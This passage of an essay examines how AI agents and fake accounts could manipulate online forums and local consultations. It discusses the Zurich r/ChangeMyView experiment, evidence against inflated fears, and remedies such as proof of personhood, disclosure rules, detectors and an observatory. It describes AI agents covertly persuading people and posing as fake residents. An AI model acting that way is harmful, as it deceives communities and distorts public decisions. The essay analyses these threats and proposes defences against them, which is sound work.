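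People also can't contest influence they never notice. Members of r/ChangeMyView found out about the Zurich experiment only because the researchers disclosed it, which a hostile operator would not do. Someone who does notice may still have no claim. If 20 fake residents helped to close a hospital, thousands of people would be worse off, but none could easily prove that the comments had changed the vote. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, thinks the experiment harmed the forum as a whole, because members may stop trusting that they are talking to people. No single member can seek a remedy for that loss.

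### Reasons for scepticism

Many earlier alarms about online manipulation turned out to be exaggerated. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed it could steer voters with personal data, but this now looks more like advertising than fact. Research has largely failed to support the fear that personalised feeds would seal people inside "filter bubbles". Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that even Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content.

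Simon and colleagues describe the evidence on the harms people fear from AI in news and politics as limited and mixed. They add that attempts at political persuasion tend to have small effects that level off, citing Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an assessment of generative AI in elections.

Attention is also scarce, however little text costs to produce. In February 2026, OpenAI traced six tweets by different accounts to a single ChatGPT prompt. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, received only 57. The difference in followers probably explains the gap. In elections, a campaign's advantage from a tool that works is further limited because rival campaigns can adopt it too.

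These are good reasons to doubt that AI agents will soon swing national elections, but they don't cover every risk. The Russian accounts of 2016 mostly broadcast messages, whereas agents can hold conversations, which persuade people more effectively. Researchers who look for changes in votes may also miss changes in what people think others believe, or in how willing they are to speak. Small forums and local consultations are probably more vulnerable than national politics, because 20 fake accounts can outnumber the real participants.

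Exaggerated warnings can do harm as well. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure, since it also spreads confusion. If people come to believe that bots are everywhere, anyone can dismiss a genuine critic as a bot.

### Proposed remedies

**Proof of personhood** is a check that a real person stands behind an account, ideally without revealing who that person is. The property company would then need 20 willing people to create 20 fake residents. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger verification one of the more promising ways to make manipulation harder, but they list serious problems. Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely.

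One proposal is to let people post anonymously after verification, repeat the checks from time to time, and charge small fees. Fees alone would not stop a well-funded operation. At $1 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 a year, or 2% of the $600,000 annual budget that a user linked to the Russian network Rybar estimated for its most ambitious influence project. A verified person can also let an agent post for her, so verification can't prove that a person wrote a comment.

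Rules requiring agents to identify themselves would help a council count agents' letters separately, but hostile operators would ignore them. Disclosure also wouldn't remove the influence, since people in the election experiments changed their views even though they knew an AI was trying to persuade them. For personal agents, it would be more useful to disclose who pays the company behind the agent when it recommends something.

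Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account as part of a coordinated operation, with a process for correcting mistakes. Mistakes could be common because, if fake accounts are rare, even a good detector may flag more real people than fakes. The same problem arises when monitoring AI agents for rare misconduct. Many of the real people flagged might be campaigners, because neighbours who organise a protest also post about the same subject at the same time.

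Independent researchers could check such systems if they had access to platform data. Platforms have some reason to resist sharing it, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue. Access would need strict privacy rules, and researchers with data from one platform would see only part of an operation that used several.

Schroeder and colleagues propose an independent observatory, a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. This proposal addresses fragmented evidence most directly, but the network would depend on companies for data. Politicians who benefit from manipulation may not force companies to provide it, and governments could abuse any power to decide which campaigns are authentic. The researchers suggest putting pressure on platforms that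 refuse to cooperate by excluding them from advertising markets or app stores.

None of these measures helps much when honest residents' agents all repeat the same mistake. The council could deal with that by checking the estimate and no longer treating the number of letters as a measure of opinion. It could also survey 1,000 residents drawn at random from the electoral roll, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. The property company could still try to persuade those residents, but it could not add 20 invented ones to the sample.
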